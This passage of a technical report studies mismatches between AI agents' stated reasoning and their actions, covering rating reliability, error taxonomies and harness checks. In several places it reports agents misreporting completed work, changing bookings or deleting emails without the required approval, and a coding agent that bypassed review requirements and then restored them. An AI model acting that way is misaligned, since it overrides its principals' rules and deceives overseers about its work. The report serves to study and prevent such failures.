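| **A: mistake** | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 80 cases (62 + 12 + 6), but luck would produce some of that agreement. If both raters handed out labels at random in these proportions, they would both say "slip" in 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of cases. Adding 4% for lapses and 1% for mistakes gives a chance agreement of 0.54. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

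```
kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)
      = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54)
      ≈ 0.57
```

A kappa of 1 means the raters always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one label dominates. Suppose two raters each label 100 cases, calling 90 slips and 10 mistakes, and never call the same case a mistake. They agree on 80% of the cases, but they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is −0.11.

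Panko gives 90% as the usual goal for reliability and 70% as possibly enough to publish an exploratory study. The raters in the table reach 70% on raw agreement but would fall short of it on kappa, so a study should state which one it reports. It should also publish the full table, because readers can't tell from a single figure which labels the raters disagreed on. Here, at least one rater saw a mistake in 14 cases, but both did in only 6. The raters disagreed most often over slips and lapses, in 12 cases, so the study should clarify those definitions first.

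Raters can also agree on a wrong label. If both believe an explanation that the agent made up after acting, kappa will be high even though the label is false.

### Where existing taxonomies put a mismatch

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways in which teams of agents fail. One of these is "reasoning-action mismatch", a discrepancy between an agent's reasoning and what it does. In one example, an agent finds the fix for a problem but reports something else. This category accounts for 13.2% of all failure labels. A run can have several labels, so we can't tell from this figure what share of runs contained a mismatch.

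MAST sorts these cases by what a reader can see. The agent that reported the wrong fix could have made a slip, or it could have decided against the right one without writing that down. MAST would give both cases the same label. Cemri and colleagues warn that similar surface behaviour can have different root causes.

Raters agreed well on MAST's labels. Three people labelled 15 runs with an average kappa of 0.88 in the final rounds, and kappa was 0.79 on systems new to the taxonomy. These figures combine all 14 failure types, so agreement on mismatches alone could be higher or lower. MAST's labels also apply to a whole run rather than a specific step, so two raters can agree that a run contains a mismatch while thinking of different actions.

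The researchers also tested language models as raters. One version matched the human labels 94% of the time (kappa 0.77), and another matched them 89% of the time (kappa 0.58). Both results imply a chance agreement of about 74%, probably because most of the 14 failures are absent from any one run, so a rater who always answers "absent" will usually be right. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which GPT-oss-120B labelled MAST's runs with 67% accuracy but found only 9.5% of the failures.

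In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) marked 841 errors in 148 logs and recorded the step where each occurred. Their categories cover reasoning, planning and system execution, but none is specifically for mismatches between stated reasoning and action. In one log, the agent wrote that it would now call a search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task. The annotators labeled this a "Tool Selection Error", which the taxonomy defines as using the wrong tool and groups with decision-making errors.

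The label "tool selection error" implies a bad decision, although the agent had announced the right one. Under the criteria for a slip, this case would be an apparent slip, unless the agent believed that printing a task would send it. The label doesn't record that the agent's words and code contradict each other, so someone searching the collection for mismatches would have to reread every tool selection error to find this one. Most of the eight language models that Deshpande and colleagues tested also had difficulty spotting tool selection errors, scoring between 0 and 0.08 on a scale up to 1, though OpenAI's o3 reached 0.53.

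TRAIL gives weaker evidence of agreement than a kappa would, because its reviewers started from someone else's labels instead of rating independently. They checked 63 of the logs and changed the labels on 5.63% of the steps in one group and 5.31% in the other, which the paper takes as high agreement. Many of the unchanged labels may also have been easy ones, since about 71% of the steps in the collection contain no error.

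A third taxonomy is meant to sort errors by cause. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 2,790 runs by agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. After annotators marked the errors, three language models explained each one without a list of categories to choose from. The researchers reduced the explanations to 4,631 short reasons, grouped them in several rounds of clustering, and edited the result by hand into 18 faults. Each error gets exactly one fault, meant to describe its mechanism rather than its surface form. For example, failing to check whether evidence exists and relying on a source that does not apply are separate faults.

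A run about a snooker match shows the benefit. The question required the losing player to have turned professional between 2010 and 2017, and the agent used the winner's date, 2016, to meet that condition. A reader looking for visible contradictions would stop at this error. The annotators traced the failure to the first part of the log, where the agent had settled on the wrong match before checking it against the question.

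However, these causes were inferred from logs and not tested with reruns, and three language models may share a bias toward tidy explanations. None of the 18 faults is a mismatch between reasoning and action, so raters have to label such a mismatch with whichever fault seems to explain it. Raters also have to choose one label when several causes combine. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per case for that reason.

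| Taxonomy | Unit labelled | Label for a mismatch | Basis for sorting | Evidence of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Whole run | Its own category | What is visible | Kappa of 0.88, and 0.79 on new systems |
| TRAIL | Step | Another category, such as tool selection | A mixture | Reviewers changed 5–6% of steps |
| Deep-research taxonomy | Group of related steps | One of 18 faults | Inferred cause | Two experts checked each case and settled disagreements |

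Raters agree more easily when they classify mismatches by what is visible, but one visible form can have several causes, so the label doesn't identify a remedy. Classifying by cause points to a remedy, but raters then have to infer something the log may not contain. Even experts can find such judgments hard. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), experts judged how agents that worked together had failed. On one dimension, whether the agents had properly grounded what they told each other, agreement was only 0.398 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

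Good agreement also doesn't show that the categories have the right boundaries. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews only failure taxonomies that reported an agreement statistic. It groups their more than sixty published categories into six clusters, and acknowledges that another team might have chosen different boundaries.

### The precedent of finished spreadsheets

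Spreadsheet researchers had the same problem earlier. Nearly all of them study finished files, where they can see a wrong cell but not what caused it. Suppose a formula multiplies a price by cell C5 when the tax rate is in C6. The file would be identical whether the spreadsheet's author clicked the wrong cell, which is a slip, or believed that the rate was in C5, which is a mistake.

In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko (2008) includes slips and lapses in a classification of spreadsheet errors but cautions that the scheme suits researchers who watch people work. Anyone who wants to use it on finished files should first test whether raters can apply it to them reliably. Errors of planning and memory happen "off the spreadsheet", in Panko's phrase, and leave few traces in the file.

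Looking only at a finished product also distorts how common each class appears. Panko describes a 1984 study in which Allwood watched students solve mathematical problems and counted 327 errors. About 60% were execution errors, such as a wrong calculation, but the students caught 83% of those as they worked. Skipped steps made up only 9% of the errors, and the students caught none of them. Each type made up 29% of the errors that remained, so the two would have seemed equally common to someone who saw only the final answers.

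An agent's log avoids some of these problems. It records the errors that the agent later corrected, though raters will see them only if they read every step and not just those before a bad outcome. Panko notes that researchers normally have to hear people talk through their work to tell whether they are following a rule or relying on general knowledge, and an agent's stated reasoning resembles this kind of commentary. An investigator can also rerun a step without the agent remembering the first attempt, as a person would.

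The log alone doesn't show whether the agent's commentary guided its action, and it may also lack the prompt or the tool definition. Without this information, raters have to guess at some causes of mismatches, as they do with errors in a spreadsheet.

### A coding sheet

The sheet below records the visible form of a mismatch separately from its cause, so that raters who disagree about the cause can still agree on what happened. Each rater fills in one sheet per mismatch without seeing the other rater's sheets.

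| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | The passage before the action, word for word |
| Stated decision | The action the agent announced, or "none" |
| Executed action | The model's raw tool call and what the harness carried out |
| Visible form | Sign flip, wrong target, omission, extra action or other |
| Tool definition | The description the model received, including any defaults |
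| Prompt contents | The model's full input at that step, including summaries and earlier instructions |
| Reruns | What the investigator changed, the number of runs and the results, or "not done" |
| Earlier errors | Any error that may have led to this one |

The last field is there because one error often causes another. Hou and colleagues test for this by correcting the earlier error, continuing the run with the same tool results, and checking whether the later error disappears.

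The rater then answers these questions in order with "yes", "no" or "unknown", and stops at the first answer that settles the label.

1. Do the reasoning, decision and action really conflict, once parser errors are ruled out? If not, write "no mismatch".
2. Did the harness change or drop the model's output? If so, write "harness fault".
3. Did an earlier instruction, step or fact fail to reach the stated decision, and does restoring it correct the action? If so, write "lapse". Anything that appears in the stated decision does not count as lost.
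4. Does the reasoning ordinarily guide this part of the action? If not, write "none of the three classes" and describe the case.
5. Did the agent recognise a rule that applied and decide to break it? If so, write "violation".
6. Did the action follow from a wrong decision or a false belief, for instance about a tool? If so, write "mistake".
7. Was the decision right, and does the agent usually carry it out correctly? If so, write "slip".

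If only the answer to question 4 is missing, the rater writes "apparent" before the class. If more than one class remains possible, the rater uses the label **undetermined**, then lists the remaining classes and the evidence that would distinguish them.

Raters should count "undetermined" as a label when calculating kappa, because leaving out the difficult cases makes any scheme look reliable. Without the 20 disputed cases in the first table, for example, kappa would be 1. Raters should also calculate kappa on logs they did not use to refine the sheet, since definitions tend to fit the cases their writers had in mind.

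### A call booked for the wrong time

Here is an invented log from an agent that manages a calendar:

```
Instruction  (step 1)  I'm in London this week. Use London time.
Reasoning    (step 9)  The client is free at 3 pm on Thursday.
                       Decision: book the call for 3 pm London time.
Tool call    create_event(title="Client call", date="2026-12-10",
                          start="15:00")
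Effect       Client call, Thursday 10 December, 15:00 New York time
```

The event is at 8 pm in London. The tool definition lists `timezone` as an optional field and does not explain what happens when the agent leaves it out. The user's calendar is set to New York.

Without a sheet, raters could defend three different labels. The agent left something out, which suggests a lapse. Its call differed from a correct decision, which suggests a slip. It may also have assumed that the calendar used London time, which would be a mistake. The table shows the answers based on the log alone and the answers after an investigator has run the tests described below.

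| Question | From the log alone | After reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Real conflict? | Yes, the times are five hours apart | Yes |
| 2. Harness fault? | No, the raw call had no time zone | No |
| 3. Something lost? | No, the decision still mentions London | No |
| 4. Reasoning guides the action? | Unknown | Yes |
| 5. Rule knowingly broken? | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| 6. Wrong decision or false belief? | Unknown | Yes |
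| 7. Usually carried out correctly? | Unknown | Not reached |
| **Label** | **Undetermined: slip or mistake** | **Mistake** |

The investigator keeps the reasoning fixed and reruns the call 20 times. The agent leaves out the time zone in 18 of them, so the omission was typical. The investigator then changes "London" to "Tokyo" in the written decision but leaves the user's instruction alone, and the agent fills in the time zone in 19 of 20 runs. This shows that the agent can use the field and that the written decision controls what goes into it.

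The agent omits the time zone only when it matches the user's location, so it may be treating the calendar as if it had switched to London along with the user. To test this, the investigator restores the original decision and adds a sentence to the tool definition: "If omitted, the calendar's home time zone applies." The agent then specifies London in 19 of 20 runs, which supports the label "mistake". A rater with only the original log should have chosen "undetermined", even though a wrong tool call directly below a correct decision looks very much like a slip.

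## Choosing checks and preventive measures for each class

People notice their slips more readily than their mistakes. In a passage Darby quotes, Reason calls mistakes "much harder to detect", partly because it isn't always obvious what a good plan would have been. If agents share this weakness, their developers need outside checks for mistakes more than for slips.

### How often people notice their own errors

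SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), a reference page on aviation safety, gives average error rates for Rasmussen's three levels of control. Slips and lapses belong to the skill-based level.

| Level of the error | People notice it themselves | People notice and correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 86% | About 70% |
| Rule-based | 73% | About 50% |
| Knowledge-based | 70% | About 25% |

The difference is much larger for correction. Someone who notices a mistyped figure can retype it, but someone who notices that a plan has failed still has to work out a better one.

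*Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) explains why slips are easier to notice than mistakes. A slip conflicts with what the person intended, so they can notice it from the act itself. A typist, for example, may know that they hit the wrong key without looking at the screen. Because a mistake matches the intention, a person can detect it only from its outcome, and only if they expected a different one. Operators who have misdiagnosed a fault often cling to their first explanation until an outsider sees the error.

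Individual studies are less uniform than the averages. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) reports that the students in Allwood's study noticed 87% of their execution errors (Panko gives 83%) and 52% of their errors in choosing a method. It also covers a 1987 study by Rizzo and colleagues, in which people searched a database under two conditions. In one, they missed similar shares of each error type: 16% of slips and lapses, 14% of rule-based mistakes and 18% of knowledge-based mistakes. In the other, they missed 5% of slips and lapses and 6% of rule-based mistakes, but 32% of knowledge-based mistakes.

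Alexander also analysed 245 incident reports from airline crews and found no significant difference in who noticed slips, lapses and mistakes. Air traffic controllers caught more than half of each. But slips made up only a fifth of the reported errors, and Alexander suggests that pilots correct most slips before they become worth reporting. If so, the reports contain mainly the slips that pilots missed, and they aren't good evidence of how many slips pilots usually catch.

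Lapses can be hard to notice because a forgotten step often produces no visible event. In a 1962 hospital study that Alexander describes, an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them. More than a third of the errors were omitted doses.

### Failed runs that look finished

There is little direct evidence on whether agents notice their slips more readily than their mistakes. In the comparison of people and models playing unfamiliar games, the models made too few execution deviations to give a useful rate.

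Agents may also lack the main advantage people have with slips, which is noticing them as they happen. A typist can feel a wrong keystroke. When an agent writes a tool call, the harness usually runs it at once, and the model next reads the result. Unless the harness pauses before running the call, the agent has to notice a slip from its outcome, as people do with mistakes.

Microsoft's ThinkingBox study shows how often agents can produce wrong outcomes without an obvious sign. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business workflows, such as refunds, hotel changes, insurance claims and software access requests. In each workflow, the agent reads a company policy, talks to a user played by another model, and changes records through tools. When the conversation ends, a program compares the records with the correct final state. The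 run fails if a value is wrong, a change is missing or the agent made an extra change. Every model attempted every workflow 20 times.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example in which a traveller asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and tells the traveller it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty.

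The researchers examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 of the models to see how many looked complete without the check on the records.

| What the log showed | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent ended with a final answer and no open question | 84.86% |
| It had also called a tool that changes records | 80.88% |
| The last tool response also contained no explicit error | 67.24% |

The final records differed from the correct ones in 98.95% of these runs. At least one field had a wrong value in 77.61%, the agent had made an unwanted change in 43.30%, and a required change was missing in 25.36%.

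A tool call can therefore be valid and run without an error while the database ends up wrong. The figures do not rule out incorrect calls in those runs. An agent may have refunded the wrong order with a valid call, or failed to fix an earlier error.

On average, about 80% of each model's failures involved a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent did not recover. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the step had worked. Each run received only one label, and this failure to recover took priority, so the 80% includes runs that also had other problems. The figure covers only failed runs, and agents that noticed and repaired such problems may have passed.

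Li and colleagues did not compare the agents' reasoning with their actions, so their results don't show how many failures were slips, lapses or mistakes. Checking the records works for all three, but it happens after the damage is done, and someone has to specify the correct final state in advance. In 477 of the 507 workflows, the check also doesn't cover what the agent told the user, so an agent that changed the right records and then misreported its work would pass.

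### Checks for slips

In a slip, the agent states a correct decision but outputs a different action, so the harness can compare the two before executing anything. The comparison is reliable only if the agent states its decision in a fixed form, such as the labelled decision line in Wang's poker experiments.

It also helps to have the agent state the result it expects. Here is the invented stock order with one more field:

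```
Holding    500 shares of stock 0417
Decision   Sell 100 shares, leaving 400.
Order      {"stock_id": "0417", "side": "BUY", "shares": 100,
            "expected_holding": 400}
Check      500 + 100 = 600, which is not 400. Order held back.
```

This check catches a wrong side or a wrong number of shares. It would also stop the agent that believed a positive quantity meant a sale, although that agent's error was a misunderstanding of the tool, not a slip. It would not stop an agent that misread the earnings figures and sold 100 shares, because that agent would still hold the 400 shares it expected.

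When an order doesn't match the agent's written decision, the harness should return the order to the agent or a person rather than rewrite it to match. The written decision may be wrong if the agent's reasoning does not guide its orders. The harness should also keep the original decision and order, because an agent asked to resolve the mismatch might change its decision to fit the order.

Some interfaces turn a small slip into a valid but harmful action. If negative quantities sell and positive quantities buy, an agent that drops the minus sign buys when it meant to sell. Requiring a named option, such as BUY or SELL, lets the harness reject an order that leaves out the side. The agent can still write the wrong word, so named options prevent only some sign flips.

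Rejecting malformed input is useful even when nobody knows the class of the error. *Reducing number entry errors* points out that a user may type a stray decimal point by accident, because they think it is harmless, or to conceal something in the accounts. The software does the same harm in each case if it processes the result as a valid number.

An agent can also identify objects by name instead of by index or coordinates. An instruction to click at (600, 400) or open row 7 doesn't show which object the agent intended, whereas "the Submit button on invoice 2214" does. The harness can refuse the action if it finds no such button or more than one. For a payment, it can require both the account number and the account holder's name, so that one wrong digit would usually lead to a refusal instead of a payment to a stranger.

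A preview shows what an action would do before it happens. For a deletion, it should list the files the operating system would actually remove. In the Windows incidents described earlier, the command named the intended folder but the system acted on a different path, so a preview based on the command's text would have looked correct.

Undo makes an error less harmful, as when a word processor keeps a temporary copy of a deleted file. Alexander notes that this helps only if the user realises something is wrong. A harness could move an agent's deleted files to a holding folder for a week, but somebody would still have to notice they were gone within that time. Nobody can reverse a completed trade, so the preview is more important for trades.

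Comparing an agent's stated decision with its action catches no mistakes, because a mistaken agent does what it decided to do. It also usually misses lapses, since an agent that has lost an instruction no longer mentions it in its decision. Nor does it catch an agent that announces it will break a rule and then does so.

### Consistency in robots and screen-using agents

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests comparisons of this kind on robots. A model writes a short plan, such as picking up a can of soup, and then generates movements for a robot arm, which may pick up the cream cheese instead. To prevent this, the model proposes several sequences of movements for the same plan, and a simulation predicts where each would lead. A separate vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, chooses the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the plan, and the robot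 carries out only that sequence.

This approach improved success on familiar tasks by 8% without further training of the robot's model. On tasks that required new combinations of skills, it did up to 15% better than earlier methods. It suits these robots because their plans were usually right. On one set of familiar tasks, the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements.

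If the plan were wrong, the same procedure would choose the movements that best carried it out. The procedure also depends on good predictions. In the simulated experiments, these came from copies of the environment, which an agent working on a live website or in a real market rarely has.

An agent can also learn to act more consistently with its plans. *PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that operate phones and computers. Ordinary training scores an agent on its final action, so when it plans correctly but taps the wrong button, the plan gets a low score too. PACT protects plans that agree with a reference. It then keeps the reasoning fixed and trains the model to prefer the correct action over the wrong one it produced.

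PACT raised task success on the AndroidWorld benchmark from 60.34% to 68.97%, compared with training on outcomes alone. On another benchmark, AndroidControl, it raised agreement between plan and action from 83.71% to 89.74%, which leaves about one step in ten inconsistent. Because the two results come from different benchmarks, they don't show how much of the extra success came from better agreement.

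Rewarding agreement between reasoning and action requires a way to measure it. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) uses a rule that searches the reasoning for words about typing, tapping or scrolling and compares them with the type of action executed. It also compares details such as the text to enter or the direction of a swipe. Contradictions get a negative score, and reasoning too vague to check gets a score of about zero.

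A rule like this will miss many wrong-target errors, because tapping the wrong button is the same type of action as tapping the right one. An agent could also avoid the penalty by writing vague reasoning, or by writing reasoning to fit the action it was going to take anyway. PACT reduces the second risk by holding the reasoning fixed while it corrects the action. Developers who reward consistency should check that the reasoning remains specific and still influences the action, for instance with the edit and swap tests.

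Mismatches can also enter through the training data. *GUI-Libra* (2026) used a language model to write reasoning for recorded on-screen steps. The model could choose a different action from the recorded one if it had a good reason, but the click coordinates still came from the recording, so the text might describe one button while the coordinates pointed to another. The researchers filtered the data before training to improve the agreement between reasoning and action.

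### Checks for lapses

The simplest protection against a lapse is to repeat the instruction just before the agent acts. Before each order, the harness could insert the owner's standing instructions, such as "Buy no more of stock 0417 until the earnings report is out." It should copy them from the owner's message, since the agent's summary may have left them out.

A reminder helps but doesn't guarantee compliance. In some sessions of the controlled version of the inbox case, the agent deleted emails without approval even after a reminder. The harness gave the reminder once, at the start of the continued session. Repeating it before every deletion might work better, but the experiment didn't test this.

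Fresh reasoning before each command also prevented most of the violations in the file-lock experiments, and clearer event labels helped one model keep track of changes. A harness can prompt this reasoning by requiring the agent to write down an object's current state, and its source for that information, before changing the object. The extra text takes time and costs money, so this requirement makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse.

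Reminders before an action can't help if the agent forgets to act. In Alexander's airline reports, most lapses came to light incidentally, through routine checks of the aircraft's settings and performance. Interruptions contributed to 20 of the lapses and to none of the slips. An agent's harness could run a checklist at the end of each task and after each interruption, such as a compaction or a failed tool call. The checklist should compare the user's requests with the records. In the quiet-room case, it would have found an empty field even though the agent had reported success.

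**Rules outside the prompt.** A rule that the software enforces holds even if the agent forgets it. In the inbox example, the harness could block each deletion until the user clicks a button to approve it. Concurrency's *Webinar Best of Build 2026* (2026) describes an open standard for such rules, the Agent Control Specification. The standard provides fixed allow-or-deny decisions at five points in an agent's work, including before the agent writes to memory and before it uses a tool.

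This works only for rules a program can test. A program can block purchases of stock 0417 before a certain date, but it can't reliably enforce "be tactful with this client." Someone also has to keep the rule up to date. If the owner changes their mind and nobody removes the block, it will stop purchases the owner now wants.

*History-Aware Reasoning for GUI Agents* (2025) trains screen-using agents to make better use of earlier steps. The researchers found that this training alone weakened the agent's ability to find the right place on the screen, so they added training tasks for that ability. A measure against memory lapses can therefore make wrong-target errors more likely, and developers should test for both after any change.

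A reminder doesn't help an agent that remembers the instruction but writes the wrong word in its order. It also won't correct a bad forecast or stop an agent that knows the rule and has decided to break it.

### Checks for mistakes

To find a mistake, a check needs something that does not share the agent's error. One option is to have a program or a second model recompute the decision from the same observations, without the agent's reasoning, much as an outsider can spot an operator's misdiagnosis. The harness then compares the two answers before the agent acts.

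A program is the better choice for a calculation. The poker rule and the bandit formula each take a line or two of code. In the inventory simulation, a program could have estimated when the delayed shipments would arrive and shown the agent that it was about to run out of stock.

A forecast is harder to check because the checker may make the same mistake. Two models trained on similar data may both misread an earnings report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The second model should also reach its own answer before it sees the first one's argument. A mistaken argument could mislead it, much as reasoning transplanted from another run usually determined the agent's move in the grid world.

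Many mistakes about tools are easier to prevent with clearer tools than to catch. In a case from *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), an agent had to update an existing incident record. It gave the incident's ID to a tool that searched by incident number, and the search failed. The agent concluded that the incident did not exist, created a new one, and did the rest of its work on the wrong record.

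The tool's definition could have included an example of a valid number. The tool could also have returned the error "this is not an incident number", since a search with the wrong kind of identifier cannot show whether the record exists.

One of the failed ThinkingBox runs has a similar problem. An employee with read-only access to a program asked for permission to make changes. Company policy required the agent to handle this as a new access request, but the agent tried to grant the permission directly. The tool refused because the employee already had access to the program. Its message was accurate but did not include the next step.

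**Training on outcomes.** Microsoft researchers used the ThinkingBox check as a reward to train Qwen3.8-27B in *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*. The model attempted each training task eight times. Each attempt earned 1 if it passed the check and 0 if it failed, and training made passing attempts more likely. The model could learn nothing from tasks it always passed or always failed, so the researchers selected 187 tasks of intermediate difficulty, none of them from the benchmark.

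| Result on the 507 workflows | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Workflows passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Workflows passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

The model became more consistent without solving a wider range of workflows. The reward depended on the outcome, so the results don't show which class of error became less common. Microsoft also cautions that such training rewards only what the check requires, and that nobody has measured whether the improvement carries over to unrelated work. The reinforcement learning on bandit tasks also improved agents' choices, but that result is for the task they had trained on.

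Repeated attempts can also help a developer choose between measures. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 of the workflows every time and failed 106 every time. Choosing the best of several attempts would help with those 106 only if a success appeared after more than 20 tries. Consistent failure suggests missing knowledge, an unclear tool or a persistent bad habit, and calls for a change to the agent or its tools. The model sometimes succeeded on the remaining 160 workflows, so a check that rejects bad attempts could help there.

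Recomputing a decision also misses some mismatches. If the harness compares only the agent's decision with the recomputed one, it will miss an error in the order the agent then places. If both the agent and the checker lack the owner's instruction to wait, they may agree on a purchase the owner had ruled out. A checker that looks only for the most profitable trade may approve one that breaks a rule.

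### Checks for violations

An agent that intends to break a rule may do so despite knowing about every reminder, so the main protection is to remove its ability to break the rule. In another ThinkingBox workflow, a traveller asks to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money, and told the traveller it was done.

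Microsoft calls this a violation of company policy, but its account does not include the agent's reasoning. The agent may have decided to ignore the rule, lost track of it, or wrongly concluded that it did not apply. A booking system that requires a manager's code would stop the change in all three cases. After the training described above, the model left the booking and its payments alone in all 20 attempts, though it failed one because it omitted a tag. Training lowered the risk on this workflow, whereas a required code would prevent the agent from making the change by that route.

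Permissions work only if the agent can't change them. The coding agent that removed a project's review requirements, merged its code and then restored the requirements had permission to do all three. Its developers could have given it an account that can propose code but can't change the review requirements.

Microsoft recommends human approval for changes that are hard to reverse, although it has not measured how much this helps. The person approving an action should see its effect, such as "refund $300 to this card", and not only the agent's argument for it, because a mistaken agent may argue convincingly for a wrong action.

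**Reviewing the whole log** can reveal that an agent broke a rule even when the final records are correct. For example, an agent might skip a required identity check and then make the change that the real customer wanted. *Willful Disobedience* presents AgentPex, a tool that uses AI to evaluate agents' logs, because outcome-only tests can miss unsafe tool use and broken rules. The review should cover actions as well as reasoning, since the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what models do.

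**An easy way to comply.** Reason would also look at what makes the violation attractive. Darby reproduces a balance sheet by the psychologist Petra Klumb that lists the perceived benefits of breaking a rule, such as saving time and getting the job done, and the costs, such as accidents and sanctions. The benefits are immediate, while the costs seem remote.

Developers often train and judge agents by whether they finish the job. If asking for approval counts as failing to finish, the agent has a reason to avoid asking. Developers can give it a working way to request approval and count "waiting for the manager" as a successful end to the task. Similarly, the ThinkingBox check in the hotel workflow lets the agent pass only if it leaves the booking unchanged.

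Permissions don't prevent bad actions that fall within their limits. If the trading agent may buy up to 1,000 shares, the limit won't stop it from buying 100 by accident, or from making a purchase under 1,000 based on a bad forecast.

### When most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms if mismatches are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 1% of them, or 100, are mismatches. A checker catches 90% of the mismatches but also wrongly flags 5% of the other actions:

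```
True alarms    90% of   100 =  90
False alarms    5% of 9,900 = 495
Real share     90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%
```

About 85% of the alarms are false, even though the checker correctly passes 95% of consistent actions. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* warns that false alarms erode operators' trust in their warning systems. A person who has dismissed five or six alarms in a row may dismiss the next one without reading it.

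The table shows how the result changes with different checkers for the same 10,000 actions.

| Checker | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 90 | About 50 | 65% |
| Two checkers like the first, and both must flag the action | 81 | About 25 | 77% |

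Wrongly flagging fewer actions greatly increases the share of alarms that are real, while catching every mismatch barely changes it. This is another reason to compare fixed fields where possible, because a program that compares SELL with BUY is far less likely to misinterpret its input than a model reading a page of free text.

The last row assumes that the two checkers err independently. Two language models may misread the same ambiguous sentence, and the second will then confirm many of the first one's false alarms. A language model paired with a program that checks the expected holding is more likely to come close to 77%.

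The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the agent's actions are mismatches. If 10% were mismatches, which is within the range of execution gaps on mobile phones, the first checker would give 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, so two thirds of its alarms would be real. A developer who tests a checker on a collection with many errors will therefore see a higher share of real alarms than in live use if the live agent rarely makes errors.

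Limiting the checker to the most consequential actions reduces the review work, though it doesn't change the share of alarms that are false. If 500 of the 10,000 actions involve money or deletions and have the same 1% mismatch rate, a person will see about 29 alarms instead of 585. For the rest, the harness can return a flagged action to the agent for another attempt and involve a person only if the conflict persists. A false alarm then takes a few seconds of computing time, if the harness has not already executed the action.

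The alarms alone don't show how many mismatches the checker misses. In the example, the checker passes 9,415 actions, 10 of which are mismatches, so a random sample of 500 passed actions would contain about 0.5 mismatches on average. Planting known errors in a test environment, for example by swapping BUY and SELL in 200 orders, and counting how many the checker stops is more efficient. The planted errors should also include wrong accounts, lost instructions and bad forecasts, because a checker that stops every swapped order may still miss all of these.
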